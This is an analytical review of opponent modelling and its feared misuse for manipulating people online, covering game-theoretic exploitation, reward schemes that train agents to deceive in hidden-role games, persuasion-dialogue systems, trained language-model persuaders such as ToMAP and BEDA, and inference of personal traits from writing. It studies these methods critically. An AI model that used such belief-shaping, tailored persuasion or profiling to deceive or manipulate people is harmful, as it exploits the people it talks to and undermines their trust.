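# Opponent Modelling and the Manipulation of People Online: Misuse, Harms and Defences

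## What opponent modelling is and why its misuse is feared

Opponent modelling is a technique from game theory and artificial intelligence in which one agent builds a model of another, uses it to predict what the other will do, and chooses its own moves accordingly. An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a chess program, a trading algorithm or a person. Researchers developed the technique on board games and poker, then applied it to negotiation, robot football, tutoring software and self-driving cars. Some of them now worry that a fraudster, a company or an intelligence service could use an AI system to model an ordinary person in an online conversation (the target) and change what that person believes or does.

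The worry draws much of its force from games, where good modelling plainly wins. Games also show when it stops winning.

### Definition and main kinds

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the field, defines a model as a function that takes some part of the interaction history, meaning what the modeller has observed so far, and returns a prediction about the other agent. The prediction can be the agent's next action, its current goal, a belief, or a label such as "aggressive" or "defensive". A model that predicts actions can be written P(a | H), the probability that the agent takes action a after history H.

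The definition also covers programs that help the people they model, such as a tutoring program that works out which misconception a pupil holds or a dialogue system that guesses what a caller is trying to book. The word "opponent" stuck because much of the early work concerned competitive games such as chess. Chess programs traditionally used minimax, which plans against a flawless adversary. Real players have blind spots, and researchers saw that a program with a record of those blind spots could do better. Poker gave researchers another reason to model opponents, since a player's bets are evidence about their hidden cards.

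The simplest models count an opponent's past moves. "Fictitious play", which dates from 1951, predicts that the other player will choose each move as often as they have so far, and later versions keep separate counts for different situations. Type-based methods start with a list of predefined opponent types, give each a starting probability, and update those probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observed action. Plan recognition works backwards from actions to the goal and steps that would explain them. Recursive reasoning simulates the other agent's thinking, including what it thinks about the modeller ("I think that you think that I think").

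All four have counterparts in a chat with a stranger. A program could count how often the target replies to flattery, classify them as a "lonely pensioner" or "bored student", infer that they are trying to sell a car, and estimate whether they suspect a scam. That last estimate is a second-order belief, a belief about what someone else believes.

Each method also has a weakness that matters when the target is a person. Counting can take many observations. Using types is faster, but Bayes' rule only compares the listed types with one another, so a program can become almost certain of one when the person's true type is not on the list. Plan recognition mostly assumes that the observed agent does not know about the observer, which is why the literature calls it "keyhole" recognition. Recursion takes more computation as it gets deeper, though a few steps may be enough. Albrecht and Stone cite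 an analysis of human play in which people reasoned about one and a half steps deep on average, and simulations in which going beyond two steps brought no significant benefit.

### A worked example: rock, paper, scissors

Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Suppose someone plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A modeller who has found this out can work out what each reply earns per round:

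- Paper: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25
- Rock: 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = 0
- Scissors: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25

The best reply is to play paper every time. The cautious alternative is equilibrium play, which here means choosing each move at random with equal probability. It earns 0 on average against any opponent, so nobody can beat it in the long run. Game theorists call the extra 0.25 exploitation, meaning a gain over cautious play that comes from acting on an opponent's predictable weakness.

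Always playing paper is risky because an opponent who notices will switch to scissors and win every round, so the modeller then earns −1 per round. One noticed round cancels the gains from four unnoticed ones. If q is the chance that the opponent has caught on in any given round, always playing paper earns an average of 0.25(1 − q) − q per round, which is positive only if q is below one in five.

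Finding the habit takes time too. Suppose a modeller considers just two types, this rock-lover and a purely random player, and starts with even odds. Each rock multiplies the odds of "rock-lover" by 1.5, and each paper or scissors multiplies them by 0.75. Ten rounds with five rocks raise the probability of "rock-lover" to only 64%, and forty rounds with twenty rocks raise it to 91%. The opponent may also be faking the habit, playing rock until the modeller settles on paper and then switching to scissors. According to *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023), Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist known for his work on poker, described this as the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem.

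Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, describe the same dilemma more generally. Equilibrium play gains too little from weak opponents, while the best reply to an estimated model is vulnerable to errors in the estimate. McCracken and Bowling, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, offered one answer, "ε-safe" strategies, which can lose at most ε more than safe play. In the example, a player could follow the always-paper rule in a fraction ε of rounds and choose at random in the rest. With ε at 0.2, the player earns 0.05 a round from the opponent who favours rock and loses at most 0.2 a round to one who has worked out what the player is doing. More recently, *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) measures how badly each candidate exploit could fail before using it, but only in games small enough for a computer to solve completely.

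Results from actual tournament programs mostly agree with this arithmetic. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) used 43 programs that hobbyists and researchers had written for competitions of 1,000 rounds a match. Always playing paper lost by an average of 614 points a match, and by 999 against the program that exploited it most. Random play averaged 0. The overall winner, Greenberg, was an important exception, gaining an average of 288 points a match and losing by fewer than 4 to the opponent that did best against it. It extended an earlier champion that runs many predictors side by side and plays whichever strategy has lately worked best. So the trade-off between profit and safety is much less steep for a modeller that keeps checking its own predictions than for a crude one. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters,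 gained 201 points a match.

Lanctot and colleagues also trained a neural network on games among 30 of the programs and had it predict the moves of the 13 it had not been trained on. It was right 55.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Habits seen in some members of a population thus help to predict the behaviour of others, and someone who wants to model people they have just met would rely on this.

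Those opponents were programs, and most of them could not change their approach during a match, as people can to some extent. In Brockbank and Vul (2021), *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, 192 students each played 300 rounds against one of eight bots. Every bot predicted the student's next move from one kind of habit and played whatever would beat it. The students were not told how their bot worked. The two simplest bots kept only three running counts, such as how often the student repeated a move or shifted to the one that beats it. Most students beat these bots, 17 of 21 in one case and 22 of 26 in the other. The three most complex bots kept 27 counts, for example of what the student tended to play after each pair of earlier moves. Against the two most successful of these, only 8 of 46 students at least broke even. The rest could see they were losing but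 could not find the habit the bot was exploiting.

Opponent modelling is useful when the target is predictable and does not adapt. Brockbank and Vul found that people may fail to adapt even when they are trying to win, and that 27 numbers can be enough to beat them. They studied undergraduates playing a game with three moves, so it would be rash to base a theory of propaganda on their result.

### From games to conversation

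A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, so it can answer questions, hold a conversation and write in whatever voice a user requests. When opponent modelling is done with a large language model, the interaction history H becomes everything the target has typed, and a move becomes a message.

Conversation differs from rock, paper, scissors in two ways. It is not zero-sum, since a person whom a chatbot persuades to see a doctor has probably gained. It also has no payoff table. A player who correctly predicts rock knows to play paper, but a persuader cannot tell which message will change a target's vote just from knowing that the target is 60, anxious and fond of dogs.

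Manipulators online also usually have less to lose from being caught. In the game, an exploiter who is caught loses as much as a win would have earned, whereas an online target who catches on usually just closes the window. If the loss from discovery in the earlier formula is 0.01 instead of 1, exploitation stays profitable until the chance of discovery passes 96%. This figure is only an illustration, and a state whose operation is exposed may lose far more. But it shows why a method that fails with most people, as spam does, could still be worth using.

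Opponent modelling draws on theory of mind, which Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, define as the ability to infer others' mental states, including their beliefs and intentions. They tested whether language models that play well against a changing opponent also have an accurate picture of that opponent, and found that a model can play well without predicting its opponent well. Giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correct beliefs about its opponent improved both its predictions and its choices, but having it write out its own beliefs in more depth, or keep its own notes, did not reliably help it forecast from the history of play. Similarly, after extra training in prediction, a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got better when told what type of opponent it faced but worse when it had to work that out.

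If this carries over from games to people, the weakness would hinder a manipulator who already holds a file on the target less than one who must learn everything during the chat. However, GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and other researchers are working directly on the weakness. *SOM* (2026) gives language-model agents an explicit, separate model of each opponent, a diagram of causes and effects that the agent revises as it sees new moves. It reports better results than strong existing methods across several games.

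The people who might want such a tool include those who run influence operations, which are organised efforts, usually by a hidden sponsor, to change what a population believes or does. A typical operation runs fake accounts whose operators pose as local residents or as supporters of a cause. Human operators have had to choose between studying a few targets closely and sending thousands of people the same message. A program that keeps a separate model of everyone it talks to would not have to choose, which is the main reason opponent modelling is relevant to influence operations.

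### Early warnings

The first warnings were about machines exploiting other machines. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, catalogued ways one automated system can go wrong because of another. In what he called adversarial optimisation, the attacker uses a model of the victim to find situations that the victim's own model of the world handles badly. Financial traders do something like this when they make trades designed to look like the start of a trend, so that other traders' algorithms follow. In a related case, the attacker hides some of the true evidence and needs no false evidence. Manheim expected that "simple agents will be manipulated by agents with more accurate opponent models", and he thought bots on social networks were probably already using similar strategies. He supported this apparent pattern with toy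 models and examples but did not measure it.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined how 29 directions of AI research might help prevent human extinction and what harmful side effects each might have. Three of the directions concern models of people. A system that has learned someone's preferences could satisfy their short-term wishes to win their trust, and later exploit that trust. A system that can infer beliefs could work out what a person would have to see or hear to adopt a particular belief. Models of attention, memory and bias could aid manipulation more generally, and Critch and Krueger pointed out that social media platforms were already using models of their users to build addictive features.

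Critch and Krueger did not conclude that the research should stop, and one of their examples shows why. A doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient her intern knows is allergic. The intern infers that the doctor has not heard about the allergy, and asks her. An assistant that could not model her beliefs would have to assume that she wanted to harm the patient or that the allergy had gone. The intern's inference protects the patient, but a dishonest intern could use the same inference to work out what the doctor would fail to notice. Critch and Krueger call such research "dual use" and say explicitly that their scenarios are possibilities to avoid, not forecasts.

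In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) gave the best early reply to this worry, which they partly shared. They argued for building AI that is better at cooperation, and conceded that understanding others also helps anyone who wants to coerce or deceive them. But they expected mutual gains in coercive skill to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train hard remain about as evenly matched as before, while gains in cooperative skill add up. This argument assumes that both sides improve, but a person facing an organisation whose software has practised on thousands of others has had no comparable training. The gap might close if people had their own software to recognise the tactics and warn them. Without such software, the argument offers them little reassurance. It also applies only loosely to manipulation, because Dafoe and colleagues define coercion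 as the use of threats or force, though they count deception among the skills that serve it.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a technique for choosing actions according to how they will shift an observer's beliefs, and warns that the same mechanism could in principle train agents to deceive users systematically. It adds that the technique works only in fixed games with known roles and does not extend to open-ended deception in ordinary language. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It scores how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether participants change their beliefs or behaviour, which is sensible because a model could easily use such tactics often and have little effect.

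### The misuse argument in six premises

Put together, the case for treating opponent modelling as a serious misuse risk runs as follows.

1. **Software can build a usable model of a person from text.** "Usable" means that it predicts something a manipulator can act on, from what the person writes in the conversation or has written elsewhere.
2. **The model makes influence stronger.** The fair comparison is with the best message the manipulator could have sent to everybody. Beating silence, or a badly written advertisement, proves little.
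3. **Some of that influence is manipulation.** A doctor who adapts her explanation to a frightened patient is also using a model of the listener, so the argument needs a line between her and the fraudster, and philosophers draw that line in different places.
4. **An operator can do this covertly to real people.** Volunteers in a laboratory know that they are in a study. The argument needs people who take the program for a fellow human, or who at least do not know whom it serves.
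5. **Capable actors want to do it.** They must have the motive and the means, and they must also prefer individual modelling to cruder methods that may be cheaper.
6. **The harm is serious, and defences do not remove it.** Detection, disclosure rules, company safeguards and plain public wariness all count as defences here.

Some of the premises can be true while others are false. Someone could accept that software profiles people accurately but deny that the profile helps to persuade them, because of the missing payoff table. If premise 2 is false, covert chatbots may still do harm through their numbers and fluency, but opponent modelling adds little to the danger, and rules against profiling would target the wrong thing. Premise 5 can be false even if the first four are true, if operators find that a thousand identical posts serve them well enough.

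Premise 4 is tied to the lesson from the games. A target who does not know that anyone is modelling them has no reason to change their behaviour, like a player who favours rock and never notices that the opponent keeps playing paper. This is the natural argument for making AI systems disclose what they are and whom they work for. Brockbank and Vul's results suggest a limit to this argument. Their students knew that they had an opponent and could watch the score, but most of those who faced the more complex bots still lost.

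## How a model of the listener is used to deceive or persuade

A conversation has no table listing the payoff of each possible remark, so a program that can predict a listener's opinions still has to work out what to say. Researchers have tackled this problem in two settings. In games of deception, a program chooses actions that mislead the other players about whose side it is on. In persuasion dialogues, it chooses arguments that raise the listener's belief in some claim. The work on persuasion is much closer to a chat with a stranger, though its mathematics is less neat.

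### Deceiving other players about a hidden role

In party games such as Werewolf and Among Us, players have to cooperate without knowing who is on their side. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built a computer game like this, in which six soldiers move around a map. The four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge, which takes two of them. A lone red soldier must find and shoot the general, and a lone green soldier earns points only by cutting down trees. Only the red soldier can see the colours of soldiers in view, and nobody can speak, so blue players have to judge the others by their actions.

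The researchers trained the players by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually comes to favour whatever earned more. In half of the training runs they gave red an extra reward for misleading others, using a method they call Bayesian belief manipulation. Red estimates how an onlooker would interpret an action and calculates:

ρ = π_red(a) / [P(red) × π_red(a) + P(green) × π_green(a) + P(blue) × π_blue(a)]

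Here π_red(a) is the probability that a red soldier in this position would take action a, and P(red) is the onlooker's current belief that the soldier is red. The denominator is how likely the action was to someone unsure of the soldier's role. By Bayes' rule, the onlooker's new belief that the soldier is red is P(red) multiplied by ρ. The extra reward is −log ρ, which is positive if the action lowers suspicion and negative if it raises suspicion.

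Suppose a blue soldier sees another soldier fire a shot. Before the shot, the blue soldier thought the other was red with probability 0.2, and green or blue with probability 0.4 each. A red soldier would fire here with probability 0.6, and a green or blue one with probability 0.1. The weighted average probability of firing is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.2, so ρ is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and suspicion that the soldier is red rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Red's extra reward is −log 3, or about −1.1. If red walks up to a tree instead, which a red or blue soldier would do with probability 0.05 and a green one with probability 0.5, ρ is 0.05 / 0.23, or about 0.22. Suspicion then falls to about 0.04 and red earns about 1.5.

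If an onlooker is already certain that the soldier is red, ρ equals 1 for every action, so red gains nothing by trying to fool them. Since each ρ is the new belief divided by the old one, the rewards over a whole game add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first belief to the last, ignoring the small discount on later rewards. Red therefore cannot profit by arousing suspicion and then calming it.

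ρ is hard to estimate because what a shot reveals depends on what the onlooker thinks red can see. If blue knows that red has spotted the general, a shot in his direction gives red away. If blue doesn't know the general is there, red may get away with it. Aitchison and colleagues trained a separate part of the program to estimate what blue thinks red can see. Each player predicted what the others were predicting about it, and training corrected these guesses against the others' actual predictions. A manipulator who targets people can check such guesses only by asking them.

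The researchers discarded that part after training because the program no longer needed it. The finished player runs no explicit model of anyone's beliefs, but it has habits that misled other players during training. Someone who inspected it for a model of its victims might not find one.

The project, funded by Australia's Department of Defence and Office of National Intelligence, made four training runs with the extra reward and four without. By the end, blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.707 when facing ordinary reds and 0.617 when facing reds with the extra reward. A blue player who ignored everything that happened and only counted the soldiers of each colour would score 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceptive reds left blue worse off than if it had observed nothing. The averages support this, but the 95% intervals (±0.08 and ±0.07) both contain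 0.659, so the data also fit a weaker effect.

The deception did not help red much either. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, in a game where a win scores 10 and a loss scores −10, so it still lost most of the time. Blue took longer to find a winning strategy against deceptive reds but eventually did just as well.

Red agents without the extra reward never learned to deceive, but green agents did, even though they had no reward for it. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had started imitating green, blue had become hostile to anyone who looked green, and green had to hide its role to survive.

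### Deciding when to hide and when to reveal

Bayesian belief manipulation always pushes onlookers away from the truth, which is a drawback when some of them are allies. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* replaces the fixed reward for deception with an estimate, learned from play, of how many points each combination of the other players' beliefs tends to be worth. Its program works out how its actions would change those beliefs over the next one, three or five updates, and favours actions that lead to valuable combinations. It makes its role easier to guess when being recognised would earn more points.

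One main test was Avalon, a game in which two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players. A spy wants the loyal players to misjudge it and its partner to read it correctly. The program played some games of Avalon with one shared model for all onlookers and others with a separate model of each. The other main test was Aitchison and colleagues' game, Rescue the General. The table gives the win rates.

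| Method | Avalon | Rescue the General |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 34% | 10% |
| Bayesian belief manipulation | 24% | 5% |
| Shared model, one update ahead | 36% | 19% |
| Shared model, three updates ahead | 42% | 21% |
| Shared model, five updates ahead | 41% | 7% |
| Separate models, one update ahead | 56% | not tested |
| Separate models, three updates ahead | 51% | not tested |

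Programs with the older deception reward did worse than programs that ignored beliefs, both here and in a third game about collecting coins. The paper attributes this to players trying to hide at every step, which makes them so unnaturally cautious that others notice. That is plausible, but the paper does not test it separately. Most of these gaps are also small compared with the noise. The 21%, for example, has a standard error of 14 points.

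The result for separate models is firmer. In the game Avalon, modelling each onlooker separately helped more than planning further ahead. A program that did this won 56% of games while looking one update ahead, whereas a program with one shared model won 41% while looking five ahead.

Planning further ahead can even hurt, and the paper proves a bound that suggests why. If each prediction of how an onlooker will read an action is off by at most ε (on a logarithmic scale), the predicted belief after k updates can be off by up to 2kε, so the maximum error for a five-step plan is five times that for a one-step plan. The bound also loosens when the onlooker is nearly certain of something, so the method should work best on people who have not made up their minds. All the players had trained together, and the paper leaves open whether the tactics would work on unfamiliar opponents, the kind an online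 manipulator would mostly meet.

### Guessing what a listener already believes

In these games the program only had to manage beliefs about itself. To change someone's mind about where to eat or how to vote, it needs to know which arguments they have heard, which they accept and how they will reply. Hadjinikolis, Siantos and colleagues (2013), in *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, list five parts of an opponent model: the other party's beliefs, abilities, preferences, objectives and strategy. A fraudster who rings a pensioner, for instance, would like to know whether she believes banks phone their customers, whether she can make an online transfer, what she cares about most, what she wants from the call and how she usually deals with strangers.

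Hadjinikolis and colleagues' program models only beliefs, as a list of arguments that the other party probably knows. It records what the person says and adds guesses about what they have not said yet, based on earlier conversations with other people. In their example, someone proposes an Indian restaurant because a chef recommended it in the newspaper. The other speaker objects that one chef's opinion proves little, and the first replies that this chef has won a national award. If the second speaker later meets someone else who cites the same article, they can reasonably guess that this person also knows about the award, and have an answer ready.

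The program measures the strength of such a guess as a proportion. If 100 people have cited the article and 40 of them went on to mention the award, the link has a weight of 0.4. If the person has also used another argument that points to the award with a weight of 0.5, the program treats the two links as independent and combines them to get 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Online shops recommend products in much the same way.

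The exact calculation takes too long when there are many links, but random sampling gives a good approximation. About 385 samples should keep the error within 0.05 in 95% of cases, however large the web of arguments. The main constraint is data. After a single conversation, every link has a weight of 1 because the only person who used the first argument also used the second. An organisation with thousands of recorded chats would not have this problem. The method also assumes that people believe what they say, and Hadjinikolis and colleagues tested it only on randomly generated webs of arguments. They showed that the sampling works, but not that the guesses about people are correct or help to win arguments.

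Rienstra, Thimm and Oren (2013), in *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation*, dealt more directly with what a program does not know. Their opponent models are recursive, so they cover what the opponent knows, what the opponent thinks the program knows, and so on. The basic version assumes the model is correct and looks for the best next move. A more careful version assigns probabilities to different possible models. The most elaborate adds "virtual" arguments, which stand for arguments the opponent might have but the program has never seen. The program can then treat a line of argument as risky even when it has no reply to it on record. This partly addresses a weakness of type-based models, which consider only the types on their list. Rienstra and colleagues found that the additions improved a program's performance in dialogues, though again no people took part.

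### What a model of the listener is worth

A perfect model of the listener can still be useless. Suppose 70% of listeners care mainly about safety and 30% mainly about cost, and a persuader has two arguments. Argument A persuades 30% of the safety group and 5% of the cost group. Argument B persuades 10% of the safety group and 40% of the cost group.

- A for everyone: 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 22.5%
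- B for everyone: 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 19%
- A for the safety group, B for the cost group: 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 33%

Tailoring adds 10.5 percentage points, or 105 people in every thousand, compared with sending everyone message A, the best single message. That is a relative increase of nearly 50%.

A profile is useful to a persuader only if it changes which argument is best to send. Tailoring adds nothing if both groups respond to the arguments in the same way, or if they respond differently but the same argument is best for both. For example, suppose argument A persuades 30% of the safety group and 20% of the cost group, while argument B persuades 10% and 15%. Even a persuader who can tell the groups apart perfectly should send everyone A.

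Misidentifying listeners reduces the value of tailoring further. In the original example, suppose the persuader identifies each listener's group correctly with probability p, whichever group it is. Tailoring then succeeds with probability 0.33p + 0.085(1 − p), because the right argument persuades 33% of listeners on average and the wrong one only 8.5%. At 80% accuracy the success rate is 28.1%, still well above the 22.5% from sending everyone A. At 57% accuracy the advantage disappears, and below that sending everyone A works better.

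Instead of tailoring, a manipulator could use a better general argument. An argument that persuaded 35% of the safety group and 25% of the cost group would persuade 32% of all listeners, almost as many as perfect tailoring, and would need no profiles. Language models could help a manipulator find such an argument because they are good at producing many versions of a message, which could then be tested on a crowd.

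The persuader also has to know the success rates. Conversation has no ready-made payoff table that lists them, so the persuader has to estimate them by trying arguments on many people. Experiments are needed to show whether real listeners differ enough to make that worthwhile.

### A trial with people

*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) reports one such experiment, also from computational argumentation. Its chatbot argued with British participants about the £9,000 annual fee that most universities charged, always taking the opposite side to the participant.

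Building a model of the listener can take a lot of work. The researchers wrote 146 arguments and mapped which ones attacked which. Just over a thousand people rated how much they believed the arguments, several hundred more said which concerns each one touched on (student finances, fairness, the economy and so on), and another 110 ranked the concerns by importance. Those 110 also took a ten-item personality test and answered questions about their age, sex, children and whether they were students. The researchers used their answers to build decision trees that predict which of two concerns a new person will rank higher. The tree comparing the economy with fairness, for example, uses scores for conscientiousness and neuroticism.

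A new participant filled in the same short questionnaire and then chatted with the bot by choosing objections from a menu. Before each reply, the program simulated 1,000 ways the conversation might go, predicting which objections the participant would believe and raise. It scored each simulated conversation by multiplying how well the arguments matched the participant's concerns by how strongly the participant was predicted to believe the bot's position at the end. A conversation therefore had to do well on both to score highly. Each reply took between half a second and five seconds to produce.

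The comparison group talked to a bot that had the same arguments but chose among the available replies at random. Participants rated their opinion before and after the conversation on a scale from −3 to 3. The average change was 0.162 among the 126 people who had the tailored conversation and 0.139 among the 119 who had the random one, a difference of 0.023.

Hadoux and colleagues call the gain modest but still conclude that tailoring works, because the change was statistically significant for the tailored bot and not for the random one. That does not follow. Two groups can fall on either side of the significance threshold and hardly differ from each other, and the researchers report no test of the difference itself. Other figures in their results are no more encouraging:

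- About 52% of people moved towards the tailored bot's position and 41% moved away from it. For the random bot the figures were 49% and 37%.
- In conversations where the bot had answered every objection, the random bot produced the larger average change, 0.203 against 0.165.

A bot that picks replies at random is also a weak baseline. It will sometimes pick bad ones, so the tailored bot could have done better just by choosing arguments that most people find convincing. To show that the personal model mattered, the researchers would have needed a third bot that used the arguments most likely to work on the average participant.

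The trial does not prove that tailoring fails. The profile was thin, the arguments were fixed texts of a sentence or two, and many participants already had a view on a familiar political question. Hadoux and colleagues also report an earlier trial with 100 participants, in which choosing arguments by the listener's concerns worked better than choosing at random. But on this evidence an elaborate model of the listener added very little persuasion, and the obvious improvement was to let the program write its own arguments.

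### Training a persuader on simulated listeners

Language models removed the need for fixed texts. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) trained small language models, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), to persuade other language models. The target starts out against a claim, the two sides take three turns each, and after every turn the target reports how much it agrees. Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so *ToMAP* asks about both and combines the answers into a score, which runs from 0 to 100 here.

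ToMAP adds a counterclaim predictor and an attitude predictor to an ordinary persuader. The counterclaim predictor is just a prompt that has the persuader list reasons why someone would oppose the claim. If the claim is that the United States should abolish the vice-presidency, one reason might be that the vice-president succeeds a president who dies in office. The attitude predictor is a small neural network that estimates from the conversation so far how strongly the target holds each of those reasons. The persuader receives three counterclaims with their scores, such as 7 out of 8 for the succession argument and 4 out of 8 for the vice-president's casting vote in the Senate, and then writes its next message.

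Reinforcement learning trains the persuader to use this information. Its main reward is the share of the remaining disagreement that a message removes. A message that raises the target's agreement from 25 to 50 out of 100 removes 25 of the remaining 75 points, so it gets a reward of one third. A message that raises agreement from 50 to 75 removes 25 of the remaining 50 points, so it gets a reward of one half. If agreement falls, the reward is negative.

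Han and colleagues also trained persuaders by reinforcement learning without the two predictors, so the effect of practice can be separated from the effect of modelling the target. The table shows the average shift in agreement over three targets and three sets of topics.

| Persuader | Before training | Reinforcement learning only | With the model of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 12.37 | 21.76 | 24.35 |
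| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 11.76 | 14.60 | 17.48 |

In the Llama version, practice added 9.4 points and the model of the target added 2.6, so roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from practice. In the Qwen version, each added about 2.9. The paper's headline result, a 39.4% advantage over OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, mixes the two effects because it compares the fully trained Qwen version with a model that had no training in this kind of persuasion. The result also looks less impressive beside the score of 17.27 for Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter Google model that also lacked this training.

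The gain from modelling depended heavily on the target. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used as the target in training, persuaders with the predictors beat those without on every set of topics, by an average of 4.6 points. Against two models not used in training, Llama 3.1 and Phi-4, the average advantage shrank to 1.8 points, and the predictors worsened results in 5 of 12 comparisons. Against Llama, the Qwen persuader did worse with the predictors on all three sets of topics. This is probably because the attitude predictor was trained only on the Qwen target's answers (about 25,000), and different models respond differently to the same conversation.

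Other tests by Han and colleagues give the best evidence so far that the personal part of the model helps the persuader, at least against a familiar target. The Qwen version averaged 19.2 points against its practice partner. When the researchers withheld the information about the target, the same persuader fell to 14.5, about the level of one trained by reinforcement learning alone. A version trained with the list of objections but no estimate of which ones the target held scored only 11.9, apparently because a general list distracted it more than it helped.

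The persuader did not need very accurate estimates. The attitude predictor chose the correct level of agreement, out of five, 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 40% for GPT-4o. With the target's true answers in place of the predictor's estimates, the persuader averaged 19.4, practically the same as before. If that holds more widely, a manipulator would need only a rough idea of which objections matter to the target.

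Models without the special training gained little from the same information. GPT-4o's average rose from 10.2 to 11.7, less than it gained from a prompt to think for longer, and the untrained Qwen model did slightly worse with the information. Both models are now old. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 played better as soon as it had correct beliefs about its opponent, so newer models may need less practice to use a profile. Nobody has repeated the ToMAP test on them.

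The difference also grew with the length of the conversation. When each side had ten turns, the score of the persuader without predictors levelled off and then fell, while ToMAP's kept rising and finished 10.6 points higher. ToMAP repeated itself less, and it looked for common ground, conceded points and answered objections in advance more often than the untrained model. A patient manipulator would care more about the ten-turn result than about the three-turn scores, though it too comes from the familiar target.

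The targets in training and in all of these scores were language models. Han and colleagues asked human experts to read 100 of the conversations and judge the target's final position, and the experts agreed with the target's own report 78% of the time. This shows that people can tell when a language model has expressed agreement, but it does not test whether the same messages would persuade people, who do not start from an instruction to disagree and can leave. People's objections may also be harder to guess than those of language models, which learn from similar text. The counterclaims that the Qwen persuader came up with were close in meaning to those that all three targets gave when asked directly. Han and colleagues still warn that such persuaders could manipulate opinion.

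To learn from people in the same way, a manipulator would need some measure of success after each message. Few strangers will fill in a five-point scale after every reply, but a fraudster can see whether the target answers, clicks or pays.

### Choosing which facts to mention

ToMAP puts its estimates into the prompt and does not restrict how the persuader uses them. *BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses beliefs to limit what a program may bring up. In its main test of deception, a homeowner tries to make a burglar open the wrong one of two containers. A small model estimates which facts about the room the burglar already knows. The program then picks a fact that it believes to be true and that the burglar probably does not know, and a language model builds the next message around it. When the goal is cooperation, the program picks facts that both sides know. With GPT-4, this raised the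 success rate in a game about finding a mutual friend from 75% to 82.5%.

Li and colleagues included a control that the ToMAP experiments lack, in which the homeowner received random estimates of what the burglar knew. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, the homeowner fooled the burglar in 52.7% of games without any estimates, 59.3% with random ones and 73.3% with real ones, which were right about 89% of the time. So about a third of the improvement came from giving the model a fact to talk about, and two-thirds from the information about what the burglar did not know. Across the seven language models tested, real estimates beat random ones by an average of 9.5 percentage points, again with language models playing both roles.

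The method resembles Manheim's case of the attacker who hides part of the true evidence, since the program starts from something true and relies on the listener's ignorance. But the program controls only which fact is used, and the language model can still generate false statements about the rest. In one game, a watch was in a resin container, and the homeowner tried to make the container seem suspicious by pointing to a real noise coming from it. The homeowner also said that nobody had touched the other container, a plastic box. The burglar knew that a friend had opened the box three hours earlier and said so, but still chose the box.

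## What software can infer about people from their writing

The persuasion programs in the last section mostly argued with other programs, and the one that argued with people had them fill in a questionnaire first. A manipulator online usually has only what the target types. It would help to know the target's stable traits, such as age, home town and personality; their opinions; their state of mind at that moment; and, if they write under a pseudonym, their real name. Software is now good at finding many traits and some names, and fairly good at telling which political side a committed partisan is on. There is much less evidence that it can infer someone's state of mind, which is probably what a fraudster would most like to know.

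### Age, home town and personality

Attribute inference, in which a program deduces a trait that the text does not state, is older than language models. Kosinski and colleagues (2013) and Youyou and colleagues (2015) predicted private traits, including personality, from the pages people had liked on Facebook. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) lists other work that used status updates, tweets, favourite photographs and credit card spending. Such projects typically needed many people whose traits the researchers already knew, so that a program could learn which likes went with which trait. A language model learns many such associations in its general training, so anyone who can write a prompt can try attribute inference.

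*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) measured how well software can infer facts about people from their writing. In one example, a commenter complains about always getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, deduced that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

For the main test, the researchers read 520 public Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments, and recorded what they could infer about eight traits, using a search engine for the hardest cases. They then gave only the comments to nine language models. GPT-4 did best, matching the researchers' answers 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 98% for sex and 93% for place of birth down to 68% for education and 63% for income. Labelling the profiles took the researchers about 112 hours, and they estimate that a model does this work 240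 times as fast at a hundredth of the cost. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time after commercial software had removed every place name it could detect, so many of the clues must lie in slang and context.

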